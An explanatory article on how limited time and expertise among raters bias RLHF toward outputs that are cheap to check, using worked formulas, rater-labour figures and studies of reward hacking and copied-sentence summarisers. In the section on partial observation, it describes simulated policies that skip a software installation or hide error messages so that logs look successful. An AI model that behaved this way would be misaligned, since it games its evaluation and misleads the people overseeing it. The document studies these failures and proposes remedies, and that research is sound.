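# Training pressure toward outputs that are cheap for raters to check

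## How the cost of checking an answer enters training

Developers train language models partly on raters' judgments of how good their outputs are, and training makes outputs like the approved ones more frequent. The rater may be a person, an automated test or another model. Raters have limited time, skill or money, and some answers take much more of these to check than others. For example, anyone can confirm in seconds that a sentence in a summary also appears in the source article, but confirming that a free paraphrase leaves out nothing important requires reading the article.

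An output's checking cost is the time, skill or money needed to establish whether it is as good as it appears. When raters lack these, training can favour answers whose merits they can confirm quickly over better answers that take longer to check. Copied sentences, citations and passed tests all have low checking costs. This pressure is hard to demonstrate because raters may have other reasons to prefer answers that are easy to check.

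### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The classic setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first version of ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The language model in training is called the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible output for any prompt.

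Raters usually compare outputs instead of scoring them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of the method to text at OpenAI, found that people struggled to give consistent numerical scores, so each rater picked the best of four outputs instead. The effort of judging was already influencing the design, since offering four outputs at once also spread the work of reading the prompt over more candidates.

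To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every output y a score r(y) and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Under the formula, two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance. The reward model that produces the scores is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers adjust it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

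From then on, the reward model scores outputs in place of the raters. In the summarization experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, people supplied 60,000 judgments and the reward model scored two million of the policy's outputs, more than thirty for each judgment. Training raises this proxy reward, which tracks quality only as well as the raters did. Raters' random errors do limited harm because they tend to cancel over thousands of comparisons, but a shortcut that many raters share persists, and the reward model learns it as if it were part of quality. Ziegler and colleagues suspected something like this when their summarizers began copying whole sentences, because some raters used copying as a quick test of accuracy.

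Developers also restrain the policy. If it wanders far from the text it began with, it reaches outputs unlike anything the raters saw, where the reward model's scores mean little. So Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drift. Writing π₀ for the starting model and π for the policy, and leaving the prompt out of the notation, the policy maximizes the average of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

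The number β sets how expensive drift is. This objective has an exact optimum, which a short calculation brings out. Define a distribution q by

q(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(q(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Put that into the objective, and π₀ drops out. What remains is β log Z minus β times the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(π(y)/q(y)). That average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π and q, a measure of difference that is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. The best the policy can do is therefore to equal q. In words, training multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows how a modest difference in score becomes a large difference in behaviour when β is small.

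### Two answers

In a hypothetical example, a model can give two answers to a question. Answer A is sound but unambitious. Its quality is 6, which a rater can confirm at a glance. Answer B is more ambitious. Its quality is 9 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and it is right 90% of the time. B's average quality is therefore 8.1, so a developer who cared about quality would prefer it.

The rater has no time to check B and gives it a 50% chance of being right. The rater therefore values B at 4.5 and A at 6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, with this difference of 1.5, the rater picks A about 82% of the time, and a reward model fitted to many such choices will learn the same difference.

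If the policy starts with 20% A and 80% B, and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(1.5/0.5), or about 20. The odds of A rise from 1:4 to about 5:1, so the policy ends at about 83% A. The average score rises from 4.8 to about 5.8, so training looks successful to anyone watching only the score, but the average quality falls from 7.7 to about 6.4.

A stronger drift penalty makes the shift toward A smaller but doesn't reverse it. With β at 1, the policy would end at about 53% A, up from 20% at the start.

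The rater's choice depends on how much they trust an unchecked answer. If they give B a probability t of being right, B scores 9t and loses to A, which scores 6, whenever t is below two thirds.

| Rater's trust in B | B's score (A scores 6) | Rater picks A | Final share of A | Average quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 | 82% | 83% | 6.4 |
| 67% | 6.0 | 50% | 20% | 7.7 |
| 90% | 8.1 | 11% | 0.4% | 8.1 |

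The percentages depend on the scale of the scores, which is arbitrary. The threshold of two thirds does not.

### Distrustful and credulous raters

More trust gives the good result in the table's bottom row only because B deserves it. Suppose a third answer, C, makes the same kind of ambitious claim, and a hurried rater cannot tell it from B. C is right only 30% of the time, so it is worth 2.7. A rater who gives every such answer a 90% chance of being right scores C at 8.1, the same as B, and prefers C to A about 89% of the time.

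Suppose the policy starts with 20% A, 40% B and 40% C. Training with the generous rater removes almost all of A and leaves B and C with about half of the outputs each. B and C receive identical scores, so training doesn't change the ratio between them. Average quality is 5.4, which is worse than if the model always answered A. With the sceptical rater at 50% trust, the policy again ends at 83% A, and average quality is about 5.9. Scepticism works better in this mixture because the unchecked answers are right only 60% of the time, which is below the threshold.

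The same shortage of checking can push training in opposite directions, depending on how much the rater trusts unconfirmed answers. A distrustful rater marks down whatever is unconfirmed, which moves the policy toward outputs that are easy to check: safe, plain, perhaps copied. If the rater is credulous and rewards merits without confirming them, the policy moves toward outputs that look impressive, whether or not they have those merits. The same person may distrust an unfamiliar proof and accept a confident paragraph of history. The right level of trust depends on how often the policy's unchecked answers are right, which the rater does not know and which training itself changes. Adjusting trust only trades one error for the other, whereas checking lets the rater give B a 9 when it is right and a 0 when it is wrong, and do the same for C.

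The argument also applies to the automatic rewards developers train on, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the key or whether a program passes its tests. If the tests cover only three cases, any program that handles those three will pass even if it fails on others, much as a credulous rater would accept it. A checker that rejects every answer in an unfamiliar format, including correct ones, has the same effect as a distrustful rater.

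### How much time raters have

How thoroughly human raters can check answers depends on the job, and public information about this is incomplete. The fullest figures come from workers, in a survey of 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA (a union of workers at Google's parent company) and TechEquity (a non-profit group), presents the results. The workers' median pay was $15 an hour. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker described fact-checking all day at five minutes a task. Another had five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text. A third said that time beyond the estimate was unpaid.

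The respondents volunteered through social media and worker networks, and some rate search results or moderate content and never judge a chatbot's answers, so the percentages are weak evidence about raters as a whole. The individual accounts are more useful because they show what a task with too little time looks like. Another of the survey's figures may matter as much for training. A third of respondents said that every week they frequently skip tasks or pass them on because the allotted time is too short. If the skipped items are mostly the ones that take longest to check, the reward model will learn least about those items.

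Raters' expertise also limits what they can check. Android Authority, relaying a TechCrunch report, quoted instructions that told raters of Google's Gemini models to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise" in its subject, such as coding or mathematics. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google began encouraging raters in late 2024 to judge the parts they understood instead. A rater who follows the newer rule on a specialist answer is left to judge it by its tone, layout and general plausibility. Google had already permitted shallow checking in its 2023 guidelines for rating its chatbot Bard, which told workers to rely on what they knew or a quick web search and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* notes that one training example concerned the dosage of a blood pressure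 drug.

Raters' pay varies widely. Generalist raters at GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, start at $16 an hour, while "super raters", who usually hold a master's degree or a doctorate, get $20 or more for the same kind of work (Fraizer, 2025, *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*). Mercor, which recruits specialists to train and grade models, advertises $10 to $150 an hour and says its average is $86. It says it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, and they grade outputs against detailed rubrics (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'*). Mercor also offered a project at $16 an hour to people who had earned $21 an hour on a very similar one, labelling data for Meta, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*.

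At the expensive end, OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to write answers to expert questions, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Each question took about two hours, so an answer cost about $200. Five minutes at the survey's median wage costs $1.25. Checking an expert's answer may take less time than writing it, but the gap gives some idea of what it would cost to check every comparison thoroughly. Raters clearly do hurry, but nobody in these accounts measured whether that changed any particular Google or Meta model.

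### Length, flattery and easy tasks

Training on preferences has other side effects that are easy to confuse with this one, especially a tendency toward longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained seven-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences and grouped the outputs by length. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human ratings, the average output grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and only 2% of the gain in reward came from better scores among outputs of similar length. The share was 27% on a set of dialogues and 53% on technical questions. The researchers then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting outputs to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on the dialogues, compared with 58% and 63% for ordinary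 RLHF. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have been biased toward longer answers.

Length is very easy for a rater to observe, but a reward model can learn to favour it without any shortage of checking. In the dialogue data, the labels came from a program rather than a rater. The program generated the preferred and rejected outputs from contrasting instructions, and the reward model still came to favour length. Where human raters do reward length, credulity may be part of the reason, since a distrustful rater ought, if anything, to mark long answers down because every added claim is one more thing to confirm.

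A flattering answer agrees with what the rater already believes or praises the rater's work. We can separate the effect of flattery from the effect of difficult checking by asking whether a preference would survive if checking were instant and effortless. In the example above, the preference for A does not survive, since B beats A about 95% of the time once the rater can see that B is right. A preference for flattery could survive, because people can enjoy it even when they have all the facts. In practice the two effects mix, because a rater who cannot look something up will often fall back on what they already think.

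In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He listed five properties that help: agreement on what counts as a good solution, checks that take seconds, checks that run in parallel, a close match between the check and real quality, and a way to rank solutions from better to worse. Sudoku has most of these properties, but an essay may not, since checking all its statements can take longer than writing it. Wei's law concerns differences between tasks, and implies that AI should advance fastest where verification is easy. The pressure toward outputs that are easy to check instead acts between two answers to the same question. It arises when the fourth property is missing, so that the check is fast but measures something other than quality. Wei also points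 out that people can make checking easier by preparing an answer key for a mathematics problem or a thorough set of tests for a program. With an answer key, the rater in the example could have confirmed B as quickly as A.

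## Two mathematical models of limited checking

Economists studied this problem in workplaces long before it arose in chatbot training. An employer who pays only for the part of a job that can be measured may get more of that part at the expense of the rest. The standard treatment is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected such pay to make teachers neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Another is piece-rate pay in factories, which can raise output but lower quality when only quantity is easy to measure.

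In their model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and how tired the worker gets depends only on the total. The employer sees noisy signals of performance on some tasks and pays a wage that rises in proportion to them. A reward for one task then draws attention away from the others.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people willingly do some work without a bonus. In home remodelling, for example, a homeowner can easily measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. On a fixed wage, the contractor will work up to some point and split the time however the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on punctuality pay better than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor spends no time on detail. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though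 punctuality is valuable and measurable. The closest counterpart in RLHF is to train less hard on the score, for instance with a larger drift penalty.

### A fixed budget of effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this argument to AI. Reward hacking means raising the score in ways that do not serve the developer's purpose. In their model, the quality of an output has N dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluator responds to only K of them. The policy has a fixed budget of effort. Effort eᵢ on dimension i produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. The developer gives each dimension a weight wᵢ and wants the total

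w₁g₁(e₁) + w₂g₂(e₂) + … + w_N g_N(e_N)

to be as large as possible. After training, the policy behaves as if it were maximizing the same sum with different weights:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that the evaluator covers
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that the evaluator misses

The number rᵢ is the evaluator's own weight on dimension i, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the developer's true aims, drives the policy's behaviour. Wang and Huang assume only that a language model's behaviour fits this pattern, not that the model calculates these quantities.

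Under their Proposition 1, if the evaluator misses at least one dimension, the policy puts no more effort into any missed dimension than the ideal allocation would, and strictly less whenever both allocations give every dimension some effort. The total true value is always lower than it could have been.

The proof uses the ratio of the policy's weight on each dimension to the true weight, which Wang and Huang call the distortion index, Dᵢ. It equals 1 − λ for every missed dimension and is higher for every covered one. At an optimum, the last unit of effort must bring the same return on every dimension, since otherwise the policy could gain by moving some effort. Suppose that effort on a missed dimension exceeded its ideal level. Diminishing returns would lower the return on the last unit there. To keep returns equal, effort would have to exceed its ideal level on every other dimension too,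 because none of them has lost more relative weight than this one. A fixed budget makes this impossible, so effort on a missed dimension cannot exceed its ideal level. The loss of value follows because the ideal allocation is unique, which makes every other allocation worse.

### An example with square roots

Suppose a developer gives clarity and accuracy a weight of 1 each, and the evaluator judges only clarity, also with a weight of 1. The quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split of effort is then 50/50.

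With λ at 0.5, the policy's weight on clarity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and its weight on accuracy is 0.5. When returns to effort follow a square root, the optimal effort on each dimension is proportional to the square of its weight, so the policy puts four times as much effort into clarity as into accuracy.

| λ | Effort on clarity / accuracy | Change in clarity | Change in accuracy | Change in true value |
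|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 / 45 | +5% | −5% | −0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80 / 20 | +26% | −37% | −5% |
| 0.9 | 99 / 1 | +41% | −86% | −23% |

The total falls much less than accuracy does, partly because clarity improves. The evaluator's score rises in every row, so a developer who looked only at that score would see progress.

Wang and Huang want developers to compute the distortion index before releasing a model and use it to predict which qualities will suffer. They interpret an index above 1 as too much effort on a covered dimension and an index below 1 as too little, but the example shows that this is wrong. At λ = 0.5 the index for clarity is 1, yet effort on clarity rises from 50% to 80%. If the evaluator gave clarity only half its true weight, the index would be 0.75, and clarity would still get 69% of the effort. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the best allocation,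 so only the relative sizes of the indices matter. The dimension with the highest index gains effort and the one with the lowest loses it.

### How far the assumptions hold

Wang and Huang say that no alignment researcher should find their axioms deniable, but the budget axiom is easier to dispute than this suggests. Computation is always finite, but the argument also requires that improving one quality leaves less computation for another. A language model may be able to write clearly without using any of the computation it needs to get the facts right. Quality can also fall without any shortage of effort, as in the previous section's two-answer example, where the policy lost quality just by giving the safer answer more often.

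The model also treats the dimensions as separate, so effort on clarity does nothing for accuracy. In practice, rewriting a muddled argument often exposes a mistake in it. Suppose a quarter of the effort on clarity also counts as effort on accuracy. The policy then puts everything into clarity whether λ is 0.5 or 0.9, but the loss of true value is under 2%, compared with 5% and 23% before. If half of the effort carries over, the loss disappears, because putting everything into clarity is then the best choice. Wang and Huang acknowledge such links but say that some under-investment persists as long as the link is imperfect. In this example, that is true when a quarter of the effort carries over, but not when half does.

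Holmstrom and Milgrom had already built this kind of interaction into their formula for teachers' pay. When nobody can measure higher-order thinking skills, the best reward for test scores is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more teaching of basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more teaching of thinking skills. C₁₂ is how much doing more of one kind of teaching raises the cost of adding more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of teaching thinking skills rises. If the two kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's energy, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should be smaller, possibly zero. If they support each other, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be larger. Training hard on an easy check can therefore be quite safe when the effort it encourages also improves what the check misses.

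The size of the loss depends mostly on λ, which nobody has measured for a real model. In the example, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the loss from a negligible amount to nearly a quarter. Without a value for λ, Proposition 1 gives the direction of the shift but little information about its size. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing a model's behaviour with and without evaluation, which is difficult when training has already shaped the behaviour in both conditions. The formula also assumes that the part of the policy's behaviour that doesn't come from the evaluator reflects the developer's values in exactly the right proportions.

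The evaluator's weights are hard to measure for a similar reason. A reward model is a program that developers can probe, so Wang and Huang suggest calculating how its score responds to each quality. But measuring its response to accuracy requires pairs of answers known to differ in accuracy, and confirming that difference takes the laborious checking that raters skipped. A developer could still do this checking once, on a small sample. Nadaf's (2026) *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, includes an adapted version of the index that scores how well a set of test cases covers each quality.

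Proposition 1's biggest gap on checking costs is that it takes the list of covered dimensions as given, so it doesn't explain why an evaluator would cover clarity and miss accuracy. When they consider models that use many tools, Wang and Huang do assume that each covered dimension costs at least a fixed amount to evaluate, so a limited budget covers a limited number. Because tools interact in pairs, the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, and the covered share shrinks toward zero unless the budget grows as fast. This limits how many dimensions an evaluator can cover, but it doesn't predict which ones the evaluator will leave out, since the minimum cost is the same for all of them.

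A model of scientific peer review goes further. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, derive the share of claims that reviewers check from the cost of checking. The share is

q = capacity / (number of claims × cost of a decisive check)

with a maximum of 1. Each author puts a fraction e of their effort into sound work and the rest into looking good, and chooses e to maximize f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e). The function f is the return on sound work, and γ is how well appearances pay when nobody checks. At the best choice, unless it is all or nothing, the return on a little more sound work equals (1 − q)γ.

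For example, suppose f is the square root of e and γ is 1. If reviewers can check half of the claims, the author does best to put all their effort into sound work. If each check then takes twice as much reviewer effort, reviewers can check only a quarter of the claims, and the author does best to put only 44% of their effort into sound work. The effort needed for checking changes the author's behaviour directly, as it could in training if the policy plays the author's part. But the model by You and colleagues uses one average checking effort for all claims, so it cannot show authors moving from claims that are hard to check toward easier ones.

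### Raters who see part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a rater who sees only part of what the policy did, such as the log of a software installation but not the computer itself. The model doesn't include a budget for the rater's effort. In practice, the rest may be inaccessible or take too long to read.

Let s be everything that happens in one run of a task, and G(s) its true value. The rater sees a record of the run and forms a belief about what could have produced it. The rater then values the run at G_obs(s), the average value of the possibilities, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Two errors are possible:

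- overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

For a policy π, J(π) is the average true value of its runs, and J_obs(π) is the average value the rater believes they have. Lang and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF selects the policy with the highest J_obs if a given run always produces the same record and the supply of comparisons is unlimited.

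Lang and colleagues then define two ways a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy, which here is the policy with the highest true value. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and it also looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true value are both lower. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The adviser ends up better informed, but the two have no time left to plan.

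Their Theorem 4.5 covers the case where what looks best and what is best come apart. Let π be a policy that is optimal for RLHF but not in truth, and π* one that is optimal in truth but not for RLHF. Then π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any run, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, because one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging this over the runs of each policy, subtracting and rearranging gives

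[Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π)] = [J_obs(π) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π)]

where a bar marks an average. Both brackets on the right are positive, since π looks better and π* is better. At least one bracket on the left must therefore be positive as well. If it is the first, π shows deceptive inflation, and if it is the second, overjustification.

The theorem does little more than sort failures into types. It doesn't show how often they occur or how bad they are. "Deceptive" also means less here than it usually does, since the definition requires only that the rater overestimates more than before, not that the policy intends this.

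### Installing NumPy

One of their examples shows both failures in one task. A policy has installed Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The rater sees only the log. By default, the installer prints a message only if it fails. A "verbose" setting also reports success, but in a long log that the rater would rather not read. The policy can also skip NumPy, which leaves the same log as a successful default installation.

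A successful installation scores 5 points and a failed attempt loses 1. Using the verbose log lowers the score for a success to 4. An attempt succeeds half the time, so the default installation averages 2 points and the verbose one 1.5, while skipping the installation scores 0. The rater's trust is the probability they assign to the installation having succeeded when the log is silent.

| What the policy does | True value | Value to a rater with 10% trust | Value to a rater with 90% trust |
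|---|---|---|---|
| Install with default logging | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Training with a distrustful rater produces a policy that logs verbosely, giving up half a point of real value to show that the work was done. This is overjustification. Training with a trusting rater produces a policy that does nothing, since silence earns 4.5 points without the risk of a visible error. This is deceptive inflation. It also technically meets the definition of overjustification, because a policy that skips the work has no successes for the rater to underestimate, but that label fits badly because the policy isn't justifying anything.

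The policy logs verbosely when trust is below 30% and skips the work when trust is above 30%. No level of trust produces the default installation, which is what the rater actually wants. More trust raises the value of a silent log, but skipping always leaves a silent log, while an honest attempt leaves one only half the time. Lang and colleagues trained simple policies on a simulated rater's choices, varying the trust and the penalty for verbose logs, and the results matched the predicted switching points in all but four cases.

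Verbose logging is a clear case of the pressure toward outputs that are easy to check. It wins because it settles the rater's doubt, even though the rater gets a worse result. The model leaves out the effort of checking further. The rater cannot choose to spend five minutes testing whether NumPy works, so the model cannot show how the outcome would change if that test became easier.

### Modelling what the rater believes

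Ordinary RLHF treats a rater's verdict on the log as a verdict on the work. Lang and colleagues propose giving the learning algorithm a model of the rater's beliefs, so that it can infer what the rater values from the verdict. In the NumPy example, a rater with 10% trust values a silent log at 0.5 points. From the rater's verdicts on unambiguous logs, the algorithm can infer that skipping is worth 0. If x is the value of a successful quiet installation, then 0.1x + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5, so x is 5. A rater with 90% trust values the same log at 4.5 points, and 0.9x = 4.5 also gives 5. The algorithm can therefore recover the right value even if the rater's trust is badly wrong, provided its model of that trust is accurate.

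Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings, two involving NumPy and two involving CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. In the CUDA task, the policy can suppress error messages, and the rater's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

| Setting | Result of ordinary RLHF | Result when the algorithm knows the rater's beliefs |
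|---|---|---|
| NumPy, 10% trust | Installs with verbose logging | Installs with default logging (best) |
| NumPy, 90% trust | Skips the installation | Installs with default logging (best) |
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Installs and hides errors | Installs and hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Attempts a installation not worth trying | Stops without trying (best) |

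Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the version with known beliefs found it in three of the four settings. It failed in one CUDA setting because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the policy suppressed errors. The rater's choices therefore reveal only an average of the values of these two cases, and the algorithm may greatly overestimate the value of hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty ambiguity. It is also present in the other CUDA setting, and they attribute the success there to luck. The real support for the method is therefore the two NumPy results, which come from a simulated rater whose beliefs the algorithm knew exactly.

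With real people, somebody would have to find out those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of the rater's beliefs lead to only small errors in the values. But beliefs differ between raters, and nobody holds a probability for every possible state of a computer.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to loosen these requirements. Their rater thinks in terms of a few features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball, and has a belief about how strongly each one is present. Instead of the exact belief model, the algorithm can use a broader one, as long as it can represent every set of values and verdicts the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from large pretrained AI models, but the work is theoretical and they have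 not tested this.

Raters' beliefs can also change. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a study in which participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected which behaviour they preferred, and simple interventions could shift those beliefs. The NumPy rater is unsure what the agent did rather than what it can do, but the two are connected, because someone who thinks a policy is competent will probably be more inclined to take a silent log as a sign of success. A developer who measured raters' trust at the start of training might therefore need to measure it again as the raters gained experience with the policy.

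## Summaries: models that learned to copy sentences

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to summarize text, and the models learned to copy whole sentences. One of the researchers' two datasets, TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), consists of Reddit posts with short summaries added by the people who wrote them. The other consists of CNN and Daily Mail news articles with the highlights that the sites published alongside them. Researchers use these human-written summaries as references, meaning the standard against which they compare other summaries.

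Raters from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read each text and picked the best of four summaries. Their instructions described a good summary as useful, accurate about the important points and understandable on its own. For Reddit posts, the only fault listed was including information that didn't appear in the text. For news, the instructions also listed quotations that weren't word for word, but they didn't mention copying for either kind of text.

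The researchers collected the 60,000 labels during training and retrained the reward model 19 times as the labels came in. This kept the reward model up to date with the policy's outputs. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), it also required labels to come back within about 30 minutes, which made their quality hard to control.

The table shows how often each kind of summary reused a whole sentence from its source. It also shows how many of 30 summaries the researchers judged accurate, meaning that the source supported every statement. "Supervised" models first learned to imitate the references.

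| Summaries | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 1% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-2 before any of this training | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Human feedback | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised, then human feedback | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

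Extractive summaries copy sentences from their source, while abstractive summaries restate it in new words. Human feedback alone had produced an almost purely extractive model. On Reddit, the model reused the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a greeting or a filler word such as "okay". GPT-2 already skipped such openings before the training, so this isn't evidence that the reward model could distinguish useful sentences from useless ones.

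A majority of three raters preferred the copying model's summaries to the human references on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The model did slightly worse than lead-3, a method that takes the first three sentences of the text. Lead-3 won 55% of the comparisons between the two on Reddit and 60% on news.

### Accuracy or a shortcut

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that copying was the easiest way for a weak model to be accurate. GPT-2 usually got things wrong when it used its own words, but a copied sentence was nearly always true to the source. Even if every rater had followed the instructions, they would have preferred the copies, and training would have made copying more common.

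This much copying doesn't require a strong preference either, because β was only 0.03 for Reddit posts. If we treat each summary as either copied or not, going from 4% to 71% copied multiplies the odds of copying by about 64. By the first section's formula, that requires copied summaries to score only about 0.125 points higher than the rest, where the starting model's scores have a standard deviation of 1. Real training stops short of the formula's optimum, so the actual difference was probably larger. Still, the high rate of copying is weak evidence of how much the raters cared about it.

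The other explanation is that some raters looked for copying because it was a fast way to work. OpenAI described these raters' rule as "if the summary copies, then select it."

The main evidence for this shortcut is that raters preferred copied summaries to the human references. A weak model's errors can explain why raters preferred copies to its paraphrases, but not why they preferred copies to references that people wrote and that the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Lead-3 also beat the references, on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles.

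For news, this evidence is weaker than it first appeared. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up project at OpenAI, used carefully trained raters, who also preferred lead-3 to the news references. They gave lead-3 an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the references 5.54. Lead-3 was 50% longer, but it still scored slightly higher after an adjustment for length, 5.68 to 5.54.

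The researchers then examined 143 of these comparisons, including 20 in which the raters had strongly preferred lead-3. In 13 of the 20, the reference missed a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, which isn't in the dataset. In 10 of the 20, the reference contained information that wasn't in the article. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the raters had been reasonable. The 2019 raters may have had another reason to reject references, because Ziegler and colleagues cut the articles off at 500 tokens and some references probably covered points from the missing part.

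The evidence for a shortcut is stronger on Reddit. News articles usually open with their main points, but Reddit posts often open with background. In one post from the follow-up project, a woman asks how to make amends after forgetting to give her boss her schedule. The first two sentences give her age and her boss's age and explain that she has two jobs. They scored 3 out of 7 as a summary, while the woman's own summary scored 6. The trained raters generally scored simple copying poorly on Reddit, whereas the 2019 raters had almost always preferred lead-3 to the references. Stiennon and colleagues took two opening sentences instead of three and removed posts with very short or very long references, but these differences seem too small to explain the reversal.

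Even so, nobody directly measured how the 2019 raters made their choices. Ziegler and colleagues didn't report how long raters spent on each comparison, or any experiment that gave some raters more time than others. They did report that, on Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time. A researcher and a rater agreed 38% of the time according to the paper's table, or 46% according to its text. Random choice would give 25%. The raters were either using a different standard from the researchers or applying the same one carelessly, but we can't tell which from these figures.

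The instructions could also have led raters who weren't hurrying to favor copied sentences. They warned against adding information but didn't list leaving out an important point as a fault, so a conscientious rater could have read them as a request for safe summaries.

Scale's quality control also had a weakness. It mixed in test questions with known answers, and those questions used summaries from the starting model. Once the policy began to copy sentences, its summaries looked different from those in the test questions, so raters could have answered the test questions carefully and rushed the rest, although there is no evidence that any did.

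### Whether copying was a worse answer

The copying model's summaries were much more accurate than the alternatives the researchers had. The supervised model often swapped names or combined sentences in ways that made them false. Readers are better off with a dull but accurate summary than a fluent one with such errors.

In the first section's example, a safe answer was worth 6, and an ambitious answer was worth 9 if right and 0 if wrong. Suppose copied summaries are the safe answers, the supervised model's summaries are the ambitious ones, and both are worth 0 when inaccurate. With the accuracy rates in the table, copying is much better for Reddit posts, where a copied summary is worth 5.2 on average and the supervised model's 2.4. The two are about equal for news, at 5.8 and 5.7.

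The value of 6 may be too generous for Reddit, because a sentence can be accurate and still leave out the main point of the post. Ziegler and colleagues didn't measure how much of the important content each summary covered. Their sample of 30 summaries per dataset was also small, and they judged it themselves.

Copying was therefore probably a reasonable choice for that model, even if the raters favoured it for a bad reason. The greater harm may have been to further progress. When a policy nearly always copies, raters see few paraphrases, so training can rarely reward good ones. A rater who selects whatever is copied also has no basis for choosing between four copied summaries, so the policy learns little from the labels about which sentences matter. This might be why the trained model couldn't beat lead-3.

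### Training the raters

Stiennon and colleagues switched from collecting labels continuously to sending raters large batches of comparisons. After each batch, they retrained the models on all the labels collected so far. Without the half-hour deadline, they had time to examine the raters' work.

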